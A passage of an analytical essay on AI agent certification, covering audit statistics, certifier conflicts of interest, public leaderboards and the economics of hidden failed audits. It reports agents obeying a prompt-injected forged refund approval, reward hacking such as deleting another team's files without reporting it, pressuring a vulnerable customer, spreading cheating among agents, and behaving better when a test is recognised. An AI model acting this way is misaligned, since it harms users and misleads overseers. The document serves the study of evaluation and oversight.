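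A minimum score in every category prevents this if the categories are narrow enough. If the auditor had put the refund tests into a category called "orders and payments" with 80 easier tests, the agent would have passed with 108 out of 120, or exactly 90%.

Allowing no critical failures is the strictest rule and the easiest to explain to a buyer, but somebody has to define "critical". That is simple enough for an unauthorised payment, which can be checked in the payment log, and much harder for bad advice or an offensive reply. The result also depends on the number of test runs. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs, but a 95% chance in 3,000. Unless the standard fixes the number of runs, a zero-failure rule puts operators who choose more thorough testing at a disadvantage.

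A sensible standard would probably combine two of these rules. It would allow no failures in a fixed number of runs for a short list of severe actions, and require a minimum score in each narrow category for everything else. A buyer can't interpret "passed" without knowing which rule was used.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose Fellgate repairs the agent and AIUC attacks it 300 times without a single failure. The result rules out a high failure rate, but the agent could still fail occasionally.

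If an agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through all 300 without failing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual convention of 95% confidence, 300 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. They do not rule out a rate of 0.5%, at which an agent would have a 22% chance of passing every run. That chance would be higher if the operator could repeat the test and show only the best result.

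If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by n. The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 clean runs, 0.1% after 3,000, and 0.01% after 30,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the situation comes up and how much harm each failure does. If fraudsters tried forged approvals 2,000 times a month across all the shops that use Fellgate's agent, that rate would mean 20 wrongful refunds a month. That might be tolerable for refunds of about £100, but it would not be for an agent that could wire money or delete records.

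The calculation also generously assumes that the 300 runs are independent, but a tester may reach 300 by sending 30 different attacks ten times each. If the agent nearly always responds to a given attack in the same way, those runs amount to only about 30 independent tests, and the limit for a new attack rises to about 9.5%. Repeating attacks helps measure how consistent an agent is, but it doesn't replace testing the agent against a wider variety of attacks.

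It also assumes that the tests resemble what the agent will face in use. But a fraudster who finds the one wording in a hundred that works will reuse and share it, and the failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%. The 1% limit describes a typical attack from the tester's collection, so it's a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

ElevenLabs has published one of the few figures on the size of an actual AIUC-1 test. According to Limebear, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, an average of about 417 per category. If the tests were independent, no failures in a typical category would rule out failure rates above roughly 0.7% there. But Limebear doesn't give the number of failures, so readers can't work out any failure rate.

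### What a pass covers, and what can void it

KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, has an AIUC-1 certificate for a single agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. CFO Dive reported that KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli described the certification as evidence of rigour but said it "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

An agent built on another company's certified platform still needs its own certificate, but the platform makes certification faster. ElevenLabs has a certificate, and Limebear estimates that customers who build on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. The remaining requirements still matter because they include the customer's own instructions,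 data and tools, which can make an otherwise safe agent dangerous.

AIUC argued to the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set up the agent safely in its own systems, and that no assessment of the underlying model can show this either. It proposed that each assessment define an "operating envelope": the tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which the agent may work.

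A test result applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. The submission lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, and they include some that operators make all the time:

- a new model or model version, or different safety settings
- changes to the instructions, filters or sources of information
- new tools or connected systems
- wider permissions or higher transaction limits
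- a new kind of customer or a new country

If Fellgate switches to a newer model, its 300 clean runs are evidence about an agent it no longer operates. The new model may be better in general and still act on a forged approval that the old one ignored. Changing the instructions or adding a tool can have the same effect. If Fellgate lets the agent change delivery addresses, a fraudster can redirect parcels, which nobody tested for because it wasn't possible before.

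Some of the evidence can remain valid after a change. Fellgate's repaired refund limit is in the payment system, so a new model doesn't affect it, and the auditor only needs to confirm that the payment system is the same. AIUC recommends this kind of targeted reassessment when the operator can show which parts haven't changed. This gives operators a good reason to build safeguards outside the model, where they are cheaper to keep certified and harder to bypass through persuasion.

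AIUC-1 leaves most of this to the operator between tests. The standard requires operators to define which changes need formal approval, name someone to approve them and test the agent internally before release. Its examples of such changes include a new model, a material change to the instructions, and any change that moves the agent's test scores by 10% either way. The rules are useful, but they don't require a new outside test on the day of the change. If Fellgate replaced its model the week after a quarterly test, almost three months could pass before AIUC tested the new version. For a product that changes every few weeks, the certificate would often describe an older agent than the one on sale.

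Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision of the standard changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents. Two agents with current certificates may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version each operator used.

AIUC suggested a record that would deal with much of this. It would list the configuration assessed, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings, the events that should trigger a new assessment, and the current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. AIUC proposed it for banks' own files, but the same fields would make a good public registry entry. A buyer could compare the configuration in the record with the product on offer to see whether the pass still applied. In its submission, AIUC also urged the Board to publish a case study of a deployment that was restricted,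 delayed or rejected for lack of evidence, but didn't offer one of its own.

### One company in several roles

The main criticism of AIUC-1 concerns AIUC, the company that writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Schellman says AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. A tester who has spent weeks helping a customer prepare will find it harder to fail that customer.

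AIUC-1 vendors pay for their certificates and choose their auditors. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were inflated partly because companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance and says it kept its advice to the Board neutral between vendors for that reason. It also warned the Board that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

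Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that AIUC took on all these roles at the start because applying the standard to real companies helped it learn quickly where the standard was unclear. It has since brought in outside auditors, whose work it reviews for consistency, and is working on opening up the technical testing too. At the time of the interview, it still ran the tests itself because it's hard to know whether somebody else has run them rigorously. That concern is fair, but it also applies to AIUC's tests, since outsiders have no better way of knowing whether those were rigorous.

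The other reply is that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because certifying bad agents would raise claims and hurt its insurance business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case about AI developers in general. It argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, while under compulsory liability insurance, insurers would stand to lose their own capital if they misjudged the risk.

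How far this applies to AIUC depends on whose capital is at stake. Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs the policies and sets the prices, and a licensed partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, which may be higher when claims are low. If certified agents cause a lot of damage, AIUC loses money, but its partners lose much more. The partners therefore have good reason to check AIUC's work, and their scrutiny may be a better safeguard than AIUC's own incentive.

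Insurance also rewards accurate pricing, which doesn't require high standards. An insurer can cover a risky agent profitably if it charges enough. To set that price, it needs to know the agent's true failure rate, but it doesn't need to refuse the agent or tell anyone else the rate. It also bears only the losses that lead to claims under its policies. If an agent gives thousands of customers slightly wrong advice and none of them complains, the insurer loses nothing. The insurance argument is therefore a good reason to believe that AIUC wants to know how agents perform, but a weaker reason to believe that every certified agent performs well.

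### The arrangement with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with the AICPA's SOC 2 report, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

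Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes practical sense because SOC 2 covers a company's general controls but leaves out risks specific to agents, and AIUC-1 is designed not to repeat what SOC 2 covers. A buyer who wants both could get them together.

It also partly answers one of Zeltser's objections, that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority while the AICPA backed SOC 2. But an endorsement from the AICPA doesn't remove AIUC's conflict of interest. To make AIUC independent of the companies it certifies, somebody else would have to run the tests or issue the certificates.

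SOC 2 is also an odd model for a scheme that wants to be known for strictness. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that AIUC had to avoid "another SOC two", in which the standard "gets hollowed out over time" and auditors apply it inconsistently. If more accounting firms offer AIUC-1 audits, they will compete for customers, and some may do so by making their audits quick and easy to pass. Publishing each auditor's failure rate would give buyers one way to spot lenient auditors.

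## Where can the public already see named agents fail?

An operator can keep its first AIUC-1 results private because it commissioned the tests. Several groups now test AI systems that nobody submitted and publish the results, good or bad. Anyone can look up how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on ordinary computer tasks, or how often testers judged that Claude Opus 4.7 broke European law in a simulated workplace. But nearly all of these results are for models, so a shop that wanted to check Fellgate's customer-service agent would find nothing about it. The AI Agent Index covers finished products, but it records what their developers disclose and doesn't test them.

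### LARA: jobs that an agent can't do legally

Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes LARA, a free public tool for testing whether AI agents obey EU law. A model gets a job, tools such as email and customer records, and instructions that it can't carry out without breaking a particular provision of the AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A second AI plays the customer or colleague, invents the tools' output and pushes the conversation towards the violation. It can see the tested model's private reasoning, which helps it find arguments that work. Three AI judges then compare the conversation with the text of the law and mark it pass or fail.

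For the launch in May 2026, Aithos ran more than 3,000 tests on 12 models across ten scenarios, roughly 25 per model in each scenario. Human reviewers, including lawyers, checked the AI judges' verdicts and overruled them where necessary, though the two agreed about 97% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of its tests, and the worst in 7%.

In two of the scenarios, no model passed any test. In one, an elderly customer worried by notifications on her device contacts a customer-service agent that has instructions to try to sell every customer an upgrade. All the models pressured her to buy, and Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might pay the extra €13. In the other, a team leader asks for an overview of how engaged the staff seem, based on their workplace communications, and every model provided one.

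Aithos counts both as practices that the AI Act bans, but a court might not. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and an unnecessary €13 upgrade may not qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban on inferring emotions at work to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so analyzing staff emails may be legal under that provision. LARA's scores therefore partly measure how strictly Aithos interprets the law. Aithos publishes the full transcripts, so a lawyer who disagrees with a verdict can see what the agent did.

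The newest available scores, in MolTrust's *Frontier AI just got graded on EU law. Nobody passed* (2026), are from 8 June, when the leaderboard had 13 models. Claude Opus 4.8 was first with 63%, and Kimi K2.6 was last with 7%. Developers have since released several stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker: cheating on ordinary tasks

The security company Gray Swan launched a broader public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December. It has 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and the company promises to publish every result. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted 9,100 MB that another team was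 still using, then finished without reporting it.

Each model goes through 25 scenarios several times. Its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. Twenty models had scores at launch, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
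| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. Small gaps mean much less, because the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Results also depend on the choice of test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models are tied on the tracker.

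A buyer can also rely on a ranking that measures the wrong kind of failure for their purpose. Fellgate's agent failed its first audit because it obeyed a forged approval in a delivery note. Testers call this indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads while it works. The tracker has a separate benchmark for this attack, and Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on it. A shop choosing a model for a refund agent should probably care more about that result than about reward hacking.

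Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private tests to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did badly on the prompt injection test. Gray Swan has customers and partners among the companies it ranks, although that isn't evidence of bias.

### Why a model's score isn't the product's score

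An operator's instructions can matter more than its choice of model. In LARA's upgrade scenario, the operator's instruction to sell to everybody made every model fail, including the top-ranked one. Telling the agent not to sell to customers who seem frightened or confused might have helped.

Nobody had told the agents in LARA to obey the law, and a second AI was used to wear down their resistance. Aithos therefore says that the scores compare how well models resist illegal uses and don't predict how often real agents will break the law. MolTrust, which sells safeguards for agents, ignores this warning when it tells operators that their compliance is "whatever LARA says about your model" plus whatever safeguards they add. But it is right that some legal duties, such as keeping logs, depend on how a company sets up its agent, and a better model can't fulfil them.

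An agent's surroundings can also make it behave much worse than its model's score suggests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company could therefore build a team of agents on a model with an excellent score and still get a lot of cheating.

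Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate, Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this, tested one environment, and calls the result very tentative. If it holds in other environments, low cheating rates will become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests.

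According to Aithos, the organisation that provides or deploys an illegal agent is liable, and the developer of the underlying model is not. The leaderboards name the developers, so the companies that would be fined don't appear on them.

### The AI Agent Index: named products, but no tests

The AI Agent Index gets closer to what a buyer needs because it lists actual products. This survey by Staufer and colleagues found no published safety results for most of 30 widely used agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 30 have their own system card, a formal document on how the agent behaves and what its developer tested. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five agents.

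Agents that browse the web and act on a user's behalf have the most freedom, and they had no public information in 64% of the safety fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. The researchers consider thirteen agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Developers disclose much more about other subjects. Across all subjects, the researchers found no information for only 198 of 1,350 fields, about 15%. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the model's safety and disclose little or nothing about the agent they built on it.

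An empty field in the Index doesn't mean that an agent failed a test, so readers shouldn't use the Index as a list of unsafe agents. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result fills in a field, so it looks better than one that hides the same result and leaves the field blank. This gives developers a useful incentive to publish.

### What happened after Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that naming companies changes their behaviour comes from tests of software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software had to classify members of parliament from three African and three European countries as male or female, using 1,270 photographs. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, while the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8%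 to 34.7%.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
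| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and made far fewer errors. Amazon, which had not been named, had an error rate in 2018 close to where IBM and Megvii had started. Publicity does seem to have led the named companies to improve.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% then, the company would have improved about as much as IBM without anybody naming it. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and some of the new versions might have come out anyway.

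The second test used the same photographs as the first. A company could have improved its product on well-lit official portraits like these without making it as reliable on blurred or badly lit pictures.

Even so, I'd be surprised if publication had no effect.

All three companies' errors fell most for the group that the first study had highlighted, as one would expect if they were responding to it. Buolamwini and Gebru had also shared their results with the companies before publication, which gave the companies some time to prepare a fix, much as a cure period would.

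### Responses to the 2026 results

It is too early to expect a similar follow-up for AI agents. Faisal's article, published two days after the tracker launched, quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter but nobody from Google or xAI, whose models came last. Google has some reason to respond, since the worst score quickly made headlines, including *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* ("Google Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in everyday tasks") in the French trade press.

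Cheating rates were already falling before the tracker launched. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker can't have caused these improvements, because the developers released those models before it existed. Anyone who later credits it with reducing cheating will have to allow for this earlier trend.

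The same goes for LARA. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by nine percentage points, but it was listed within two weeks of the leaderboard's launch, too soon for Anthropic to have trained it in response. MolTrust did respond quickly, but it sells compliance tools and has no model on the list.

Future improvements will be easier to believe on the tracker than on LARA, because a developer could train a model on LARA's ten public scenarios, while Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. That secrecy will also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a particular run involved cheating.

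### How leaderboards differ from a registry

Aithos and Gray Swan can test most leading models without the developer's permission, because anybody can pay to use them. An invited review can give the developer more control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. The company made no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. But if a company did veto a review, the public might never know it existed, which is also the problem with private first audits.

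| | LARA | Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI Agent Index | Typical registry of certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on inclusion? | Aithos, or anyone who submits a test | Gray Swan | The researchers | The operator |
| What does it name? | Models | Models | Products | Operators or products |
| What does it record? | Resistance to illegal instructions | Cheating and other hazards | Public disclosures | Passes and self-certifications |
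| Can a bad result appear? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer disclosed it | Usually not |
| What happens after a repair? | A new model gets a new score | A new model gets a new score | The next annual update may record it | The operator gets its certificate |

Coverage is patchy everywhere. Gray Swan has reports on 78 models, but only 20 of them have a score for reward hacking. The Index's selection criteria include a developer worth more than $1 billion, and a company like Fellgate would be far too small to meet that one. A certification registry can include small companies if they apply and pay.

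The leaderboards also don't show when a product has been repaired. When Fellgate moved its refund limit into the payment system, the model stayed the same, so its score on every leaderboard would too. A registry of first audits could show both the failure and the successful retest.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap by testing products without permission. To repeat the auditor's test on Fellgate's live agent, they would have to place orders with real shops and trick the agent into paying real money. A safe test needs a copy of the agent with a dummy payment system, which only Fellgate can provide. Fellgate would therefore have to agree to publication before the first audit, without knowing the result.

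## What does a certificate tell a buyer when failed attempts are hidden?

A buyer looking at Fellgate's certificate can't tell whether the agent passed on its first attempt or its third. In the example worked out below, 1,000 agents take an audit that sometimes makes mistakes. Of the agents that pass the first time, 87% meet the standard, compared with only 46% of those that pass on a second attempt without repairs. Economists have studied hidden bad results since the early 1980s, and they have shown why buyers can't protect themselves simply by assuming the worst of a company that keeps quiet. One of their models, however, predicts that compulsory publication would benefit sellers and could leave buyers less well informed.

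### A thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 operators each submit one agent for certification. Six hundred of the agents meet the standard and 400 don't. The audit passes 90% of the agents that meet the standard and 20% of those that don't. These numbers are illustrative.

On the first attempt, 540 sound agents pass (90% of 600) and so do 80 unsound ones (20% of 400), so 87% of the 620 certified agents are sound. A buyer who picked from all 1,000 agents at random would have a 60% chance of getting a sound one, so the certificate is useful. Of the 380 agents that fail, only 60 (16%) are sound.

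Now suppose that every operator whose agent fails tries again without changing anything, up to a limit of three attempts.

| Attempt | Sound agents audited | Unsound agents audited | Sound agents that pass | Unsound agents that pass | Share of passing agents that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 400 | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Second | 60 | 320 | 54 | 64 | 46% |
| Third | 6 | 256 | 5.4 | 51.2 | 10% |
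| All three | | | 599.4 | 195.2 | 75% |

If the registry hides the failures, a buyer sees about 795 identical certificates, and 75% of those agents are sound, averaged over many repetitions. False passes have risen from 80 to 195. With no limit on attempts, every agent would pass eventually, and a certified agent would be no more likely to be sound than one picked at random.

If the registry shows how many attempts each agent took, a buyer can avoid the agents that passed on the third try, of which only 10% are sound. Agents that passed on the second try are also less likely to be sound than agents the buyer knows nothing about (46% against 60%).

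A certified agent with one failure and one pass is slightly more likely to be unsound than sound, because a failure on this audit is stronger evidence than a pass. The odds that a random agent is sound are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Sound agents are 4.5 times as likely to pass as unsound ones (90% against 20%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. Unsound agents are eight times as likely to fail as sound ones (80% against 10%), so a failure divides the odds by eight. After one failure and one pass, the odds are 1.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.84 to 1, which is a 46% chance that the agent is sound.

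The secrecy also hurts operators with good agents. Buyers who know about the retries will treat an agent that passed the first time as 75% likely to be sound, although 87% of such agents are. Buyers who don't know about the retries will assume 87% for every certificate and will get unsound agents more often than they expect.

The example assumes that an agent's second audit is independent of its first. That is roughly right if a different auditor uses different attacks. If the same auditor repeats the same tests on an agent that always responds the same way, the agent will fail again, and hiding the first failure does no harm. Most real retries probably fall between these two cases. The example also assumes that every operator whose agent fails tries again, but fees and delays would deter some of them.

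### What a repair changes

The least realistic assumption is that nobody repairs anything. Fellgate moved its refund limit into the payment system before its second audit, a repair that would work even against forged notes the auditor had never tried.

If the operators actually repair half of the 320 unsound agents among the 380 that failed the first audit, the second audit covers 220 sound agents and 160 unsound ones. It passes 198 of the sound agents and 32 of the unsound ones. So 86% of the agents that pass on the second try are sound, almost as high as the 87% for agents that passed the first time.

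| Share of unsound agents truly repaired | Share of second-try passes that are sound |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 94% |

If operators repair more than about 53% of the unsound agents, an agent that failed once is more likely to be sound than one that passed the first time. The agents that passed the first time include 80 unsound ones that nobody has had reason to fix.

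Among agents whose registry entries show only "failed in April, passed in June", the share that is sound could therefore be 46% or 94%. To make use of the failure, a buyer also needs to know what went wrong, what the operator changed and whether the auditor tested that change. A repair can be superficial, as it would have been if Fellgate had only added a line about forged delivery notes to the model's instructions.

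By the same arithmetic, secrecy does little harm when repairs are good. If half of the unsound agents are repaired and two attempts are allowed, 850 agents get certificates and 87% of them are sound, the same share as after a single attempt. The harm comes from operators who retry without repairing. This counts in favour of AIUC-1, where operators are supposed to fix what the tests find before they get a certificate, as long as they can't take an unrepaired agent to a more lenient certifier.

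### Certification shopping

An operator can apply to several certifiers at once instead of waiting to retry with one. In the example, an unsound agent has a 20% chance of passing with one certifier, but a 49% chance of getting at least one certificate from three certifiers and a 67% chance from five.

In a draft of *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) describe several ways that bond issuers could avoid having a bad rating published before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked a proposed rating could appeal, and even if it lost, the agency might leave the rating unpublished and charge a "break-up fee" for its work. Agencies also sold private assessments of how a planned merger or share buyback would affect a company's rating. The law professor John Coffee told Congress that an issuer could pay one fee to learn its likely rating and then decide whether to pay a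 second fee for the actual rating. In June 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making agencies publish all their ratings.

Operators of AI agents can get a similar preview from a gap assessment or a private round of tests. The buyer gets a better agent if the operator then fixes the problems, but if the operator switches to a different certifier instead, only the operator's record improves.

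AI developers have also benefited from hidden attempts on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A developer with weaker models could overtake a rival that had submitted only one version of a stronger model. Some of that gain may be real, because the versions differ and the developer keeps a good one, but some is luck.

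### Why silence ought to be bad news

In theory, buyers could defend themselves by treating missing information as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box of anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

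If a seller says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this will state the true number.

Among sellers who stay silent about their quality, the best always gains by disclosing it. That lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the next best discloses too, until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about his product to show. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to reveal everything. This result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer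 can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

If this worked for AI agents, nobody would need a rule about publishing failures. The operators of the 620 agents that passed the first time would advertise it, and buyers would assume that every other certified agent had failed at least once. Operators that had made good repairs would then publish the details to distinguish themselves from operators that had just tried again.

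But an operator can't easily prove that its agent passed the first time. Its certifier can confirm that the agent had no earlier failures there, but can't rule out failures at other certifiers. After the sale, a buyer can't count earlier attempts the way they could count the apples.

### When buyers don't know who took the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information to release. Asseyer and Weksler (2022) explain in *Certification Design with Common Values* that sellers with bad results therefore say nothing, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no results.

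Hiding failed audits matters a great deal for self-certification. Suppose all 1,000 agents in the example are self-certified, and a random half of them also go through one audit. The 310 that pass get a certificate. The 190 that fail stay on the registry as self-certified agents, as Fellgate's did in the spring, alongside the 500 that have never had an audit. A buyer sees 690 agents with only a self-certification, of which 330 (48%) are sound.

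If the registry marked the failures, the buyer would know that the 500 unaudited agents were 60% sound and the 190 failed ones 16%. So publication would make the remaining self-certifications more believable, because buyers would no longer confuse them with declarations that an audit had contradicted. The size of the effect depends on how common audits are:

| Share of agents audited | Never audited | Audited and failed | Share of the two groups together that is sound |
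|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 38 | 58% |
| 50% | 500 | 190 | 48% |
| 90% | 100 | 342 | 26% |
| All | 0 | 380 | 16% |

If every agent is audited, buyers can infer that an agent without a certificate failed, so unravelling works, but if only a tenth are audited, an operator can hide a failure almost perfectly. Agent certification is new, so the first row is probably closest to the current situation. Publishing failures would then raise the figure for the unaudited agents only from 58% to 60%, but it would still be very useful to anyone about to buy one of the 38 agents that failed.

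These figures assume that the audited agents are no better or worse than the others. If operators with weak agents avoid audits, fewer than 60% of the unaudited agents will be sound, and marking the failures won't change that.

*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, found that companies voluntarily disclose worse news when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received any news. A registry that showed only that an audit had taken place would therefore put some pressure on operators to reveal the result. Of the registries described earlier, only ERC-8004 does this, by making requests for checks public.

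Certifiers may have a reason to hide failed tests from buyers. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a single certifier does best by charging a fee that only some sellers pay. If every seller bought a test, buyers would treat any product without a certificate as a failure. When some sellers skip the test, buyers can't tell failed products from untested ones, so a seller who fails can still get a reasonable price. Sellers therefore risk less by taking the test, and the certifier can charge more for it while testing fewer products. The result requires that testing costs the certifier something and that better products are also more valuable or more expensive for the seller. Both conditions seem reasonable for agents, though few certification markets have only one certifier.

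Hidden results may also explain why so many schemes offer a badge instead of a score. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studies a seller who designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and who can hide a result by claiming there was none. When the test often produces no evidence, the seller chooses a pass/fail design.

Repeated testing makes the buyer's problem harder. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a seller who alone knows how many extra tests it can run, and a buyer who sees only the results the seller discloses. Fellgate's customers are in much the same position, since they may know that operators retry but not how often Fellgate did.

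### How people read silence

Many people don't draw the right conclusion from silence, even when they know that somebody has information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, which would have been pointless if the other players had assumed the worst from silence. Those who withheld information accurately predicted, on average, how the other players would react.

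Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many of the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence. A shop that buys one customer-service agent every few years gets very little such feedback. If 90% of agents had been audited and the shop took silence to mean "not audited yet", it would put an agent's chance of being sound at 60% when the true figure was 26%.

A certificate that follows hidden failures is a slightly different problem, because the buyer sees a real result that the operator selected. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment comparing these two ways of misleading people. Choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did, and some receivers partly ignored that the evidence had been selected. In the 1,000-agent example, a buyer who made this mistake would read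 a 75% certificate as an 87% one.

Neither experiment used certificates for AI agents, and a company's purchasing department may be more careful than a player in a laboratory. Whether people like or trust a seller more for admitting a failure is a separate question from whether they calculate correctly.

### Why certifiers hide rejections

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) model what happens when certifiers have to reveal whom they turned down. Their main example is academic publishing, where a researcher submits a paper to a top journal first and sends it to a lesser one if the top journal rejects it. The lesser journal's readers may then wonder whether its papers were rejected elsewhere.

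In the model, a product's quality is high, low or "abysmal", which for agents could be called excellent, adequate or dangerous. Neither the seller nor the buyers know the quality at the start, and buyers won't buy a product without a certificate. A demanding, or tier-1, certifier approves only excellent products. A basic, or tier-2, certifier approves both excellent and adequate products without distinguishing between them. A seller can apply to only one certifier at a time, so a rejection delays the sale.

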